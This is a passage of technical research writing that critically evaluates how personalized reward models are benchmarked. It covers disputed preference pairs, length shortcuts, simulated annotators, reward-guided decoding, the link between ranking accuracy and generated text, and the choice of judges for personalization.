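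The two models' total accuracies are equal when q, the share of pairs that users dispute, is one-third. When users dispute half the pairs, the personalized model wins by 70% to 67.5%. Two papers can therefore report opposite rankings without either being wrong. A developer can reuse their results only if they give the accuracies on disputed and undisputed pairs separately, because the developer can then calculate the totals using the q of their own product.

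A pooled model can score above 50% on disputed pairs by siding with the majority. If five users split three to two, it is right 60% of the time, so a personalized model with 60% accuracy is no improvement. Reporting accuracy separately for the majority and the minority shows whether a model is only siding with the majority, because such a model scores near 100% for the majority and near zero for the minority.

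Slips can make a pair look disputed even when users have the same tastes. In the earlier example of five users with identical tastes and a 10% flip rate, this happens to about 41% of pairs. A perfect predictor would score only 76% on those pairs and almost 100% on the rest, which looks like a weakness on disputed pairs but is only noise. Researchers can avoid this by using four users' votes to classify each pair, then testing on the fifth user's vote. The perfect predictor then scores 90% on both kinds of pairs.

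Splitting the test also leaves fewer pairs in each part. With 2,000 test pairs and q at 0.25, there are 500 disputed pairs. If the two models give different answers on 40% of those, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a 3-point gain could easily be due to chance, though a 10-point gain would be clear.

Users who supply many pairs can dominate an accuracy score averaged over all pairs. Averaging within each user first gives everyone equal weight, and the spread of these per-user accuracies shows whether a method fails some users badly. With only five test pairs per user, however, much of the spread is due to chance.

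### Length and style shortcuts

A model can score well by learning something much simpler than a person's tastes, such as whether they prefer longer or shorter responses. Suppose 60% of users choose the longer response 70% of the time, and the other 40% choose the shorter one 70% of the time. A pooled rule that always picks the longer response is right 54% of the time, while a rule that uses each user's group is right 70% of the time. Nine adaptation pairs are enough to identify the group correctly for about 90% of users, so a model that learns only this one fact about each user reaches 66%, a 12-point gain over the pooled rule.

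This gain is real if people differ in the length they prefer, but it doesn't show that the model has learned subtler tastes. A model that has learned only length may write empty responses, as P-RLHF did for users who preferred brevity. The remedy is to run the length rule as a baseline and report accuracy on pairs whose responses are nearly equal in length. The same approach works for bullet points, headings and other features that a short program can count.

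Artificial pairs also introduce shortcuts. When Rezk and colleagues first built Pref-LaMP, a language model wrote the rejected titles, and a linear classifier could identify them by traces of machine writing. Switching to titles by other researchers removed those traces, but the reused titles could leak information between the training and test sets. A title rejected for one abstract is also the preferred title for the abstract it was written for. If one of those pairs is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model may accept or reject the title because it remembers it.

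### When no two users judge the same pair

The disputed-pair formula needs several people's opinions of the same responses, but PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so its q is unknown. The pairs where the pooled model is least certain are an unreliable substitute. The model may be uncertain because users disagree or because the two responses are equally good, and personalization helps only when users disagree.

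Extra ratings would solve the problem for part of the data. Having four more people rate each of 500 test pairs would take 2,000 judgments. The new raters would be judging answers to questions they didn't ask, which may change what they value, but their votes would at least show which pairs people disagree on.

PReF's training relies on different people judging the same responses, so Shenfeld and colleagues used simulated users to supply the missing judgments. They kept PRISM's prompts and responses and had a language model play the participants, following a protocol from an earlier project called PERSONA. Rezk and colleagues examined the code and data and found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read a description of a participant, a prompt and two responses, then chose between the responses. The resulting training data have 1,809 response pairs, each judged by 50 simulated users, for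 90,450 choices. Rezk and colleagues extracted about 27,000 real choices from the original PRISM data.

Shenfeld and colleagues disclose this in the PReF paper. They explain why they couldn't use the original choices, note that PERSONA had reported a high correlation with human preferences, and list the shortage of real overlapping data as a limitation. But the results are still labeled PRISM. With fewer than ten answers per new user, PReF improved a measure of how well the reward ranks responses by 10 to 15% over pooled RLHF, on both Attributes and this version of PRISM. That is good evidence that PReF can recover preferences when many users share pairs and answer consistently. It is little evidence about PRISM's participants, for whom Rezk and colleagues found no gain from PReF over the pooled model. Simulated choices are easier to defend in training than in the test, where they replace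 the people whose preferences the method is supposed to predict.

A more serious problem with LoRe's PRISM result is that, according to Rezk and colleagues, the released code doesn't reproduce it. They blame a fault in how the code prepares the dataset, citing an issue on its public repository, but they don't describe the fault. Bose and colleagues had reported 71.0% for both known and new users, while the pooled model scored 64.0% for known users and 61.0% for new ones. A 10-point gain for new users would be remarkable from fewer than four noisy choices each, since even four choices can distinguish at most 16 patterns of answers. In Rezk and colleagues' own experiments, LoRe scored 56.5% on the full PRISM test. That alone doesn't refute the original result, because they used a much smaller reward model, but the 71.0% shouldn't count as evidence for personalization until someone reproduces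 it with corrected data.

Simple checks catch many of these faults. One is to search for test responses that also appear in the training or adaptation sets. Another is to assign random labels to every new user's adaptation pairs and refit the user-specific parameters. The personalized model can then learn nothing about the user's preferences from those pairs, so if it still beats a well-trained pooled model by several points, information is leaking in some other way.

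### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* tries to build pairs of answers that differ only in how well they suit the user. It starts from LaMP-QA, a dataset of questions that people posted online, each with the asker's earlier posts and a rubric listing what that person wanted the answer to cover. For each of 2,830 questions, one per user, Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers of up to 100 words. It used the rubric as a guide for the chosen answer and was instructed to avoid everything in the rubric for the rejected one.

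Five people then divided the answers among themselves and rated each one from 1 to 5, and a final checker oversaw two rounds of corrections. The table gives the average ratings as chosen / rejected.

| Subject | Pairs | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Personal rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 767 | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.84 / 1.46 |
| Lifestyle and personal development | 989 | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.88 / 1.44 |
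| Society and culture | 1,074 | 4.99 / 4.72 | 4.98 / 4.50 | 4.97 / 4.30 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

The largest gap between the chosen and rejected answers is on the rubric, at about 3.4 points, but the rejected answers also rate lower on all three general measures in all three subjects, by between 0.27 and 0.67 points. The benchmark's developers nevertheless conclude that the answers have similarly high general quality and differ only in how well they fit the person.

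Even when the average gap in helpfulness is small, general helpfulness can predict the chosen answer in many pairs if nearly every chosen answer gets full marks. In society and culture, the rejected answers fall 0.70 short of a perfect helpfulness score on average. Even if each imperfect answer lost two points, 35% of them would be imperfect. A judge of general helpfulness that got those pairs right and guessed on the rest would score about 67% without any information about the user. The raters may have marked some answers as unhelpful because they missed what the asker wanted, in which case part of the gap reflects personal preference.

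*Personalized RewardBench* reports its main results for reward models without the user's history in the input, and most of the general-purpose models score between 60% and 75%. The best result, 75.94%, is Gemini 3 Flash's score on lifestyle questions. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote all the answers, which may have helped it recognize which one it had written under a restriction.

The developers attribute the above-chance scores to overlap between personal rubrics and what almost everyone values, such as clear structure and practical advice. In their example, a student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric includes communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation, while the rejected one gives advice on the research topic and never mentions the supervisor. The explanation is reasonable, but the example also shows a flaw in how the test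 was built, because the rejected answer doesn't address the question and would be worse for any student.

The developers also checked whether style reveals which answers were chosen. Classifiers that used only function words, or only features such as length and punctuation, were 61 to 65% accurate. The developers take this as evidence that style alone can't reliably separate the answers. But if the classifiers judged answers one at a time, 65% accuracy would be equivalent to picking the chosen answer from a pair about 71% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores and independent errors. That would be as good as many of the reward models, though it doesn't prove that those models use the same cues.

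In another check, a language model paraphrased every answer, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 points. This is fairly good evidence that the reward models don't depend on particular phrases. But an answer that omits the supervisor still does so after paraphrasing, so the check can't rule out differences in general quality. The accuracies before paraphrasing also differ from the paper's main results by up to 6.5 points, which makes a change of 2 points hard to interpret.

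A better sign of personalization is how much a model improves when it receives information about the user. Adding the raw profile, ten of the user's past posts, lowered the accuracy of general reward models. The developers trained a separate model on other LaMP-QA questions to infer a rubric from the question and the past posts. Giving this rubric to the reward models restored their accuracy and often raised it above what it had been without a profile. The past posts therefore contain useful information, but the reward models couldn't extract it on their own.

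Reward models that the developers trained for this purpose gave mixed results. Adding a summary of the user's persona improved 12 of 15 results for models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only 5 of 15 for those built on a 3-billion-parameter one. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the value of knowing the user, because some of the versions without the summary still received other information from the profile. It also isn't a fair test of methods such as VPL and PAL, which normally learn from a user's past choices. The benchmark has only one pair per user, and the developers had to redesign both methods to work from text.

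A crossed design would isolate preference more convincingly. Researchers would find two users with different rubrics for the same question, write one answer for each, and test the pair on both users. Each answer would be right for one user and wrong for the other, so a model with no information about the user would score exactly 50%, however well it judged quality or style. Such pairs are harder to write because the question has to make sense for both people.

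PersonalRewardBench, which has a confusingly similar name, uses existing preference data. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with SynthesizeMe, a method that writes a description of each user to guide a reward model. According to *Personalized RewardBench*, they filtered data from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, to keep queries suited to personalization. Because people chose between existing responses, nobody had to write a deliberately flawed answer. But the filter presumably raises the share of response pairs that people disagree about, so a gain on this benchmark would overstate the gain across all user queries.

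## Checking whether ranking accuracy carries over to generated text

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses, but users read newly generated ones. Lambert and Calandra (2023) call this gap "objective mismatch" in *The Alignment Ceiling*. The reward model, the policy and the final evaluation have different objectives, so improving one may not improve the others. This is a particular concern for personalized methods, because many papers on them report only reward-model accuracy.

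### How a good ranking can fail to help

Ranking accuracy can fail to carry over to generated text partly because the policy writes responses unlike those in the test pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using an existing reward model as the true reward. A reward model trained only on stored responses ranked 76.2% of stored pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's own responses, ranked 63.0% of stored pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. Judged on stored pairs alone, the first model would look 13 points better, although it is 7 points worse on the text it would have to judge. Using the policy's own responses for three-quarters of the training prompts came close to the better result on both tests, with 73.2% on stored pairs and 65.6% on the policy's.

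A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still teach slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, whereas reinforcement learning also needs the rewards to differ. The relevant quantity is the reward variance over the policy's own responses to a prompt,

Var(r) = ½ · average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where y and y′ are two responses sampled independently from the policy. Suppose the policy nearly always writes one of four decent answers, which the reward model scores 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, while a terrible answer would get −1. The ranking may be perfect, but the four answers earn almost the same reward, so training barely changes how often the policy writes each one.

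*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var(r)^(−1/3), where Var(r) is the reward variance. Cutting the variance to one-eighth doubles this lower bound. Variances are comparable only when rewards are on the same scale, since multiplying every reward by ten raises the variance a hundredfold. Variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

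To test this, the researchers built a reward model by compressing the true reward's values without changing their order. Training with this perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than training with several models that were 59 to 66% accurate on the policy's responses. Across six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on stored pairs. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because the six included the model built to be accurate but slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where the true reward can start to fall.

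Pooled and personalized policies can therefore improve at different speeds even when their reward models are equally accurate, so stopping both after the same number of steps could favor either one. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the rewards. With a perfectly accurate reward model, it always selects the best of the N responses, however close their scores are.

### Reward-guided decoding and policy accuracy

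Reward-guided decoding leaves the policy's parameters alone and changes its choice of each token. Rezk and colleagues used a version called ARGS, which takes the k most likely next tokens and gives each candidate v the score

score(v) = log π(v given x and the text so far) + λ · r(x, text so far + v, u)

The decoder adds the highest-scoring token to the response and repeats the process. The weight λ sets how strongly the reward can override the policy. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, their log-probabilities differ by 0.69, so the decoder picks the second token only if λ times its reward advantage exceeds 0.69. The text hardly changes when λ is small and can become incoherent when λ is large.

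During generation, the reward model has to score partial responses, although it was trained on complete ones. Early on, the text may be only "The best way to", which contains nothing a user could like or dislike. The method assumes that the reward for a whole response can be broken down into useful guidance at each token. GenARM, a pooled reward model in this comparison, is trained specifically to give token-level rewards, but Rezk and colleagues found similar problems with it.

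Policy accuracy tests the combined score on held-out pairs. It is the share of pairs for which s(chosen) > s(rejected), where

s(y) = sum over tokens of [log π(token given x and earlier text) + λ · r(x, text up to that token, u)]

Replacing r with a pooled reward gives the pooled version. Rezk and colleagues use the average log-probability per token for both the unguided policy and the in-context baseline, and add the user's past choices to the prompt for the in-context baseline.

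The guided score is a sum and the unguided score is an average, which makes the two hard to compare when responses differ in length. An arbitrary constant in the reward can also change which response has the higher guided score. Suppose the chosen response has 20 tokens and a score of −30, while the rejected one has 40 tokens and a score of −45. If λ is 1 and we add 1 to every reward, the scores become −10 and −5, so the rejected response now scores higher. Adding the constant changes neither the reward model's accuracy nor the generated text, because it raises the reward of every candidate token equally. Dividing the guided score by the number of tokens would stop the constant from affecting the order.

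Even with that correction, a policy can prefer the right response of two and then write something unlike either, as Rezk and colleagues acknowledge.

### Policy accuracy on TL;DR and PRISM

The table gives the TL;DR results in percent, with methods ordered by reward-model accuracy. The last three columns give policy accuracy for three sizes of SmolLM2. MPU-Avg is a variant of the separate networks.

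| Method | Reward-model accuracy | 135M | 360M | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| MPU-Avg | 77.8 | 52.9 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| Separate network per user | 76.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| Pooled, using the last token | 73.7 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 46.7 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| GenARM | 53.7 | 53.1 | 61.6 | 62.6 |
| Pooled, averaging over tokens | 38.7 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 62.5 |
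| Unguided policy | – | 62.0 | 61.6 | 64.6 |

LoRe keeps nearly all of its accuracy when combined with the policy, and it beats the unguided policy by 16 to 20 points. No other method meaningfully improves on the unguided policy. The separate networks lose more than 20 points between the two tests, even though they rank whole responses better than the pooled model does.

Some of these losses may come from the scoring rule. GenARM and the second pooled model have almost identical policy accuracies at every size, despite a 15-point difference in reward-model accuracy. This could happen if λ were so small that only the policy's summed log-probabilities affected the score. The 9-point shortfall relative to the unguided policy at 135M would then come from summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, not from the rewards.

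Rezk and colleagues use Kendall's correlation to summarize the relationship. It compares the order of every pair of methods on two measures, and is 1 if all pairs have the same order on both, −1 if all have the opposite order, and 0 if half have each. The published values for the three policy sizes are 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09. Calculating them from the unrounded averages gives 0.21, −0.14 and −0.14, so the published values presumably count each random seed separately.

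Either way, only eight methods have both accuracies. With so few, Kendall's correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.29 if there were no true relationship, so these results are compatible with anything from no relationship to a moderate one. They also provide little evidence about whether reward-model accuracy identifies the best method. PAL had the highest accuracy (87.0%), but Rezk and colleagues couldn't use it for guided decoding. LoRe had the next highest and would have been the right choice.

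On PRISM, Kendall's correlations are between 0.17 and 0.29. Rezk and colleagues describe a "complete ranking inversion" in which VPL has the highest policy accuracy even though its reward model is 9.6 points less accurate than the pooled one, but the full results in their appendix support a much weaker claim.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, using the last token | 77.9 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
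| PReF | 74.3 | 57.3 | 59.0 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| VPL | 68.4 | 66.4 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 63.8 |
| LoRe | 66.0 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.6 |

VPL leads the pooled model by 1.9 and 1.2 points with the two smaller policies and trails it with the two larger ones. The test set is again 139 pairs, one per user, so a lead of 1.9 points is fewer than three pairs, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. The table does show that VPL caught up with the pooled model, and that someone who chose the pooled model for its reward-model accuracy would have lost at most 1.9 points.

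The pooled model's policy accuracy is 64.51% with each of the four policies. Policies of such different sizes surely assign different probabilities to the responses, so something other than those probabilities, most likely the summed reward, must have decided nearly every pair. Yet the same reward model was right 77.9% of the time when it scored complete responses. Summing its scores for fragments apparently lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, because of poor scores for unfinished text, the effect of length, or both.

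### Comparing generated titles with the user's own

Pref-LaMP allows a more direct test because it contains text that the users wrote. The policy generates a title from a researcher's abstract, and Rezk and colleagues compare that title with the one the researcher wrote. Their main measure, ROUGE-1, scores the overlap in single words. The next table gives reward-model accuracy, policy accuracy for the 7B policy, and ROUGE-1 for Qwen2.5 policies of four sizes. The in-context baseline uses eight of the user's past choices, picked either at random or for their similarity to the new abstract.

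| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy, 7B | ROUGE-1, 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Pooled, using the last token | 85.0 | 69.1 | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Pooled, averaging over tokens | 84.7 | 78.4 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| GenARM | 83.9 | 72.1 | 40.8 | 43.5 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 71.0 | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
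| LoRe-Alt | 85.0 | 66.5 | 35.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 70.0 | 40.9 | 45.3 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| In-context, random examples | – | 74.7 | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| In-context, retrieved examples | – | – | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

With the 7B policy, retrieved examples score 48.9, compared with 46.0 for the best reward-guided methods and 45.5 for the untrained model. But at 0.5B, retrieved examples do slightly worse than no examples, and at 1.5B they barely help, while reward guidance adds 1.6 points. Small models apparently can't make use of eight examples. This fits the weak performance of Wang and colleagues' in-context reward models, although retrieval prompting was also near chance in Dong and colleagues' experiments with an older 7B model.

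Some of the gain from examples may not come from personalization. Eight titles by any researcher would show a model roughly how long an academic title is and where a colon usually goes, and titles from similar papers may share technical terms with the correct answer. To separate these effects, researchers would have to run the same prompts with another author's papers on the same subject. Rezk and colleagues recommend retrieval prompting over personalized reward models for policies with 3B or more parameters. Their results support this recommendation for generating titles, even if some of the gain isn't due to personalization.

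Reward-model accuracy barely predicts the quality of the generated titles. LoRe and the pooled model are 19 points apart in accuracy, but their ROUGE-1 scores never differ by more than 0.03 points. MPU-Avg, with 67.3% accuracy, also scores within 0.05 points of them at every size. Policy accuracy is no better a predictor, since the pooled model that averages over tokens has the highest policy accuracy and some of the worst titles.

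Rezk and colleagues conclude that ranking ability and generation quality are completely decoupled. But the three methods may score so similarly because their rewards had little influence and they produced nearly the same text. For this dataset, the researchers chose the reward weight λ using a combination of ROUGE-1, fluency and policy accuracy. This rule would tend to give a small weight to a reward that damages the text, which would hide differences between reward models. All three methods still score 0.3 to 1.6 points above the untrained model, so the decoding procedure did change the output. Running it with λ at zero, and then with another user's reward, would show whether personal preferences contributed to the change.

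LoRe-Alt's low average ROUGE-1 at 7B may come from an occasional failed run. It is the clearest apparent case of accurate ranking with poor generation, with 85.0% accuracy and a ROUGE-1 of 41.1, but its ROUGE-1 scores have a standard deviation of 8.4 points across random seeds. If there were three seeds, this fits two runs scoring about 46 and one scoring about 31. VPL's figures similarly fit two runs near 46 and one near 21. Such failures would be a serious problem for anyone deploying these methods, but they wouldn't be evidence that accurate ranking usually leads to poor text. The results for P-DPO, the DPO form of Li and colleagues' method, can't be used to check the larger policies, because the published rows for 1.5B, 3B and 7B repeat the 0.5B row exactly.

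Across methods, Kendall's correlation with ROUGE-1 ranges from −0.15 to −0.11 for reward-model accuracy and from −0.16 to −0.02 for policy accuracy. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the negative correlations are a sign of reward hacking, but with about nine methods, correlations this small are indistinguishable from zero.

### When a reward model judges its own output

Earlier work on reward-guided decoding often used the same reward model to guide the text and to score the result. Rezk and colleagues repeated this circular test by counting how often each reward model scored a title generated with its guidance above one from the untrained model.

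GenARM scored its own titles higher in 100.0% of cases with the three smaller policies and 99.8% with the 7B policy. Its ROUGE-1 was 0.5 points above the untrained model's at 0.5B, but lower by 0.3 points at 1.5B, 1.6 at 3B and 0.3 at 7B. The two 0.3-point losses are within the variation between seeds, and on BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words, GenARM was slightly ahead at every size except 3B. Overall, its titles were not clearly worse than the untrained model's, but neither measure shows the consistent improvement that a win rate near 100% would suggest.

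The decoder chooses tokens that the reward model scores highly, so a high win rate on that same reward shows only that the decoder is working. VPL fails even this check, with win rates of 48 to 51%. The win rates can't be used to compare methods either. The pooled model won 99.9% of its own comparisons and LoRe won about 74%, but their ROUGE-1 scores were nearly identical.

### What word overlap can show

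Comparing the output with a user's own writing avoids this circularity, and the reference text comes from a real person instead of a language model imitating one. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* defends using ROUGE for this comparison, arguing that a person's word choices reveal their style, while metrics based on meaning ignore the surface details that make a text personal.

The argument is weaker for paper titles. Most words in a title come from the subject, and the policy can take them from the abstract, which is how an untrained model reaches a ROUGE score of 45.5. If titles have ten words, each shared word adds 10 points, so the 2.9-point lead of retrieved examples over reward guidance amounts to about one more shared word in every three or four titles. ROUGE doesn't distinguish between words that reflect the author's habits and words that come from the subject, such as the name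 of a chemical compound.

A low ROUGE score on Pref-LaMP doesn't mean that the author would dislike the generated title. Researchers usually consider several titles before choosing one, and ROUGE compares the output only with the title they chose, so a title close to another they liked can still score low. People may also want to read something different from what they write. For example, someone who writes long emails may want short answers from a chatbot. Pref-LaMP measures how closely a model imitates an author on one short, formal task, and a method that fails there could still satisfy users in conversation.

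*Rethinking Personalized Generation* also generated up to 64 responses to each prompt and used ROUGE itself to pick the one closest to the user's text. The ROUGE score of the chosen response kept rising as the number of responses grew. When the best of four general reward models made the choice instead, the score stopped improving almost immediately. The paper concludes that the policy can already write well-matched responses and that the hard part is finding them.

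However, some of this apparent potential is luck. Selecting by ROUGE uses the user's actual answer, so it benefits from every chance overlap in wording. If scores varied by 5 points between samples for no predictable reason, the best of 64 would be about 12 points above average, and a selector without the answer could get none of that gain.

Part of the gain is predictable. The researchers trained a small ranking network on the policy's internal representations of the prompt, the user's history and each response, with ROUGE-L (a version of ROUGE that takes word order into account) as the target. It selected better responses than all four general reward models on all nine datasets, though it had the advantage of being trained on nearly the same measure used in the test. When the same network guided the choice of individual tokens instead of choosing among finished responses, it recovered only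 part of the gain. Rezk and colleagues rule out best-of-N as too slow for personalization, so their poor results for personalized rewards may be partly due to how they used those rewards.

### Reward-model benchmarks and policy quality

Studies of ordinary RLHF have tested the link between accuracy and policy quality with more reward models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They let each model in turn play the true reward, which gave 90 combinations of a true and a learned reward. For each combination, they calculated how much of the possible gain survived:

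(J(learned) − J(start)) / (J(true) − J(start))

Here J is a policy's average true reward, and the three policies are the one optimized for the learned reward, the starting policy, and the one optimized for the true reward. Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. The range of label noise was deliberately wide, which makes accuracy look more useful than it would be for choosing between two carefully trained models.

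The correlation depended on the choice of test pairs. For best-of-N, accuracy was most informative on pairs of a middling and a poor response. For PPO, which moves the policy further, it was most informative on pairs of a very good and a middling response. Bose and colleagues' PersonalLLM pairs, which set each user's best response against the worst, match neither pattern. Using more responses per prompt also strengthened the correlation, even with the same annotation budget.

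Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses, which seems to conflict with the Pythia experiment. This is probably because their reward models all learned from the same responses and differed only in label noise, which presumably lowers accuracy on every kind of text. The reward models in the Pythia experiment had trained on different kinds of responses. Pooled and personalized models that share their training pairs are more like those in Wen and colleagues' study, but a personalized model that adapts to a few old choices may still do worse on new text.

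The largest test is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark where the reward model has to find the one correct response among four on most questions. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. This is strong evidence that ranking accuracy carries over to best-of-N sampling, at least where answers are right or wrong and the reward models vary widely in quality.

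With PPO, however, Malik and colleagues trained policies using 17 reward models and found that those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy had different base models, or when the reward model had been trained on a different kind of prompt, even if its benchmark score was among the highest. So if only the personalized reward model shares its base model with the policy, a comparison could show a gain that isn't caused by personalization.

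*R-Align* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Two reward models that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar accuracies on three benchmarks. *R-Align* then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each reward model, using the same settings. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Reward models with similar accuracies can therefore produce very different policies, though one pair of models can't show how common this is.

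Ordinary accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, although some mistakes hardly affect training, such as misranking two responses that the policy would almost never write. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by their expected harm to training, and argues that some mistakes even help. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually predicted policy performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

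For personalization, the closest equivalent is a test in *Personalized RewardBench*. Six existing reward models each guided a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, through best-of-16 and PPO, and a larger Qwen model scored the responses against each user's rubric. Spearman's correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For accuracy on two subsets of the similarly named PersonalRewardBench, the correlations were 0.03 to 0.14. *Personalized RewardBench* concludes that its benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

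Six models are far too few for that conclusion. Random rankings of six items have a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The result also depends heavily on InternLM2-1.8B, which came last on the benchmark but second in both downstream tests. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.70 and 0.90. The narrow confidence intervals that the paper cites to support its rankings show how precisely the test measured each model's accuracy, but they don't include the main uncertainty, which comes from having only six models.

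The PPO rankings may also reflect unstable training, because training used no KL penalty. Two of the six policies ended up worse than the starting model, and another scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.02 on society and culture. More importantly for personalization, the reward models had no information about the users. The test therefore measures whether generally good reward models lead to text that fits personal rubrics. It does not show whether a reward model that better predicts one user's choices also leads to text that user prefers.

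A study would need about 47 reward models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.4 from zero at the usual 5% significance level, and few groups will train that many personalized ones. Researchers can compare two methods without estimating the correlation by using each reward model to choose from the same set of fresh responses, then having the users judge between the chosen responses wherever they differ.

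## Judging the responses and measuring what personalization costs

*Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025), a survey, points out that only the target user can accurately judge whether a text suits them. Most researchers use a substitute for that user's judgment. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on personalization from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. Seventeen of the papers used language models as judges, and ten of those seventeen checked whether the judge was reliable. Only two of the 31 ran studies with real end users.

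| Judge | What it measures | Main bias | Check against users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Whether this person likes the response now | Inconsistency, order effects, a liking for flattery | Repeat some comparisons in reverse order |
| Another person given a description | What outsiders expect such a user to like | Stereotypes and the rater's own taste | Have the user judge the same pairs |
| Language model given a persona | What the model expects such a user to like | Mistaking general quality for fit | Compare with the user's choices, with and without the persona |
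| Language model given past choices | Fit with what the user chose before | Copying the topic or length of the examples | Test on the user's later choices |
| Explicit criteria | Whether the response meets a written list | Missing or badly weighted criteria | See whether the list predicts the user's choices |
| Similarity to the user's writing | Whether the user could have written it | Confusing writing habits with reading tastes | Ask the user which text they would rather have |

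### The user's own rating

In *PREFINE* (2025), a study of personalized story generation, participants rated stories written for them. No two people rated the same story, so the usual measures of agreement between raters don't apply. Researchers can still check each person's consistency by repeating some comparisons.

Having a few other users rate each response would help to separate its fit to the target user from its general quality. If the target user rates a response 4.5 out of 5 and other users rate it 4.4, the response is good but barely personalized. If the others rate it 3.2, the 1.3-point difference is evidence of fit.

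A user's rating can also miss errors. In Balepur and colleagues' study, a research assistant system highlighted the parts of a report that it had tailored to the user. When it highlighted nothing for a request, some participants assumed that no relevant content existed rather than that the system had made a mistake.

### Outsiders and language models as substitutes

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) was an early test of whether language models can predict a particular person's preferences. The researchers gave a model a description of a real person and two possible answers, asked which the person would prefer, and compared the prediction with the person's own choice. GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets. Its accuracy was 94.6% on Reddit data where one answer openly reflects a trait in the description, but 72.8% on PRISM, 63.5% on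 opinion surveys and 59.1% on reactions to distressing news articles. The researchers attribute the errors to descriptions that lack the relevant facts. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help predict their favourite drink.

The PRISM result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4's accuracy was still 72.7% (calculated from the published counts) when the description gave only the person's religion. The model was apparently choosing the response that most people would prefer. On the opinion surveys, giving only religion lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 58.8%, so the fuller description helped a little there.

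Keeping only the predictions that GPT-4 rated at least 80 out of 100 for certainty raised accuracy to about 90% on PRISM and 80% on the surveys. But only 12% of PRISM cases and 16% of survey cases passed this filter. On PRISM, the confident predictions were still 88% accurate when GPT-4 was given only the person's religion, so the filter seems to favour pairs with an obvious difference in quality, where personalization matters least.

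People did about as well as GPT-4. On 300 survey questions, the majority vote of three crowd workers who read the description matched the person's answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* also reports that GPT-4 beat the crowd workers on high-certainty cases, by 79.2% to 71.4%, but these figures come from only 48 and 42 cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

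A judge's agreement with outside annotators is therefore weak evidence that it can predict the user's own choices. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators, all computer science graduate students, in 90.14% of cases, but the judge and the annotators worked from the same profile. If such annotators match the real user's choice 63% of the time, a judge that agrees with them on 90% of pairs could match it anywhere from 53% to 73% of the time.

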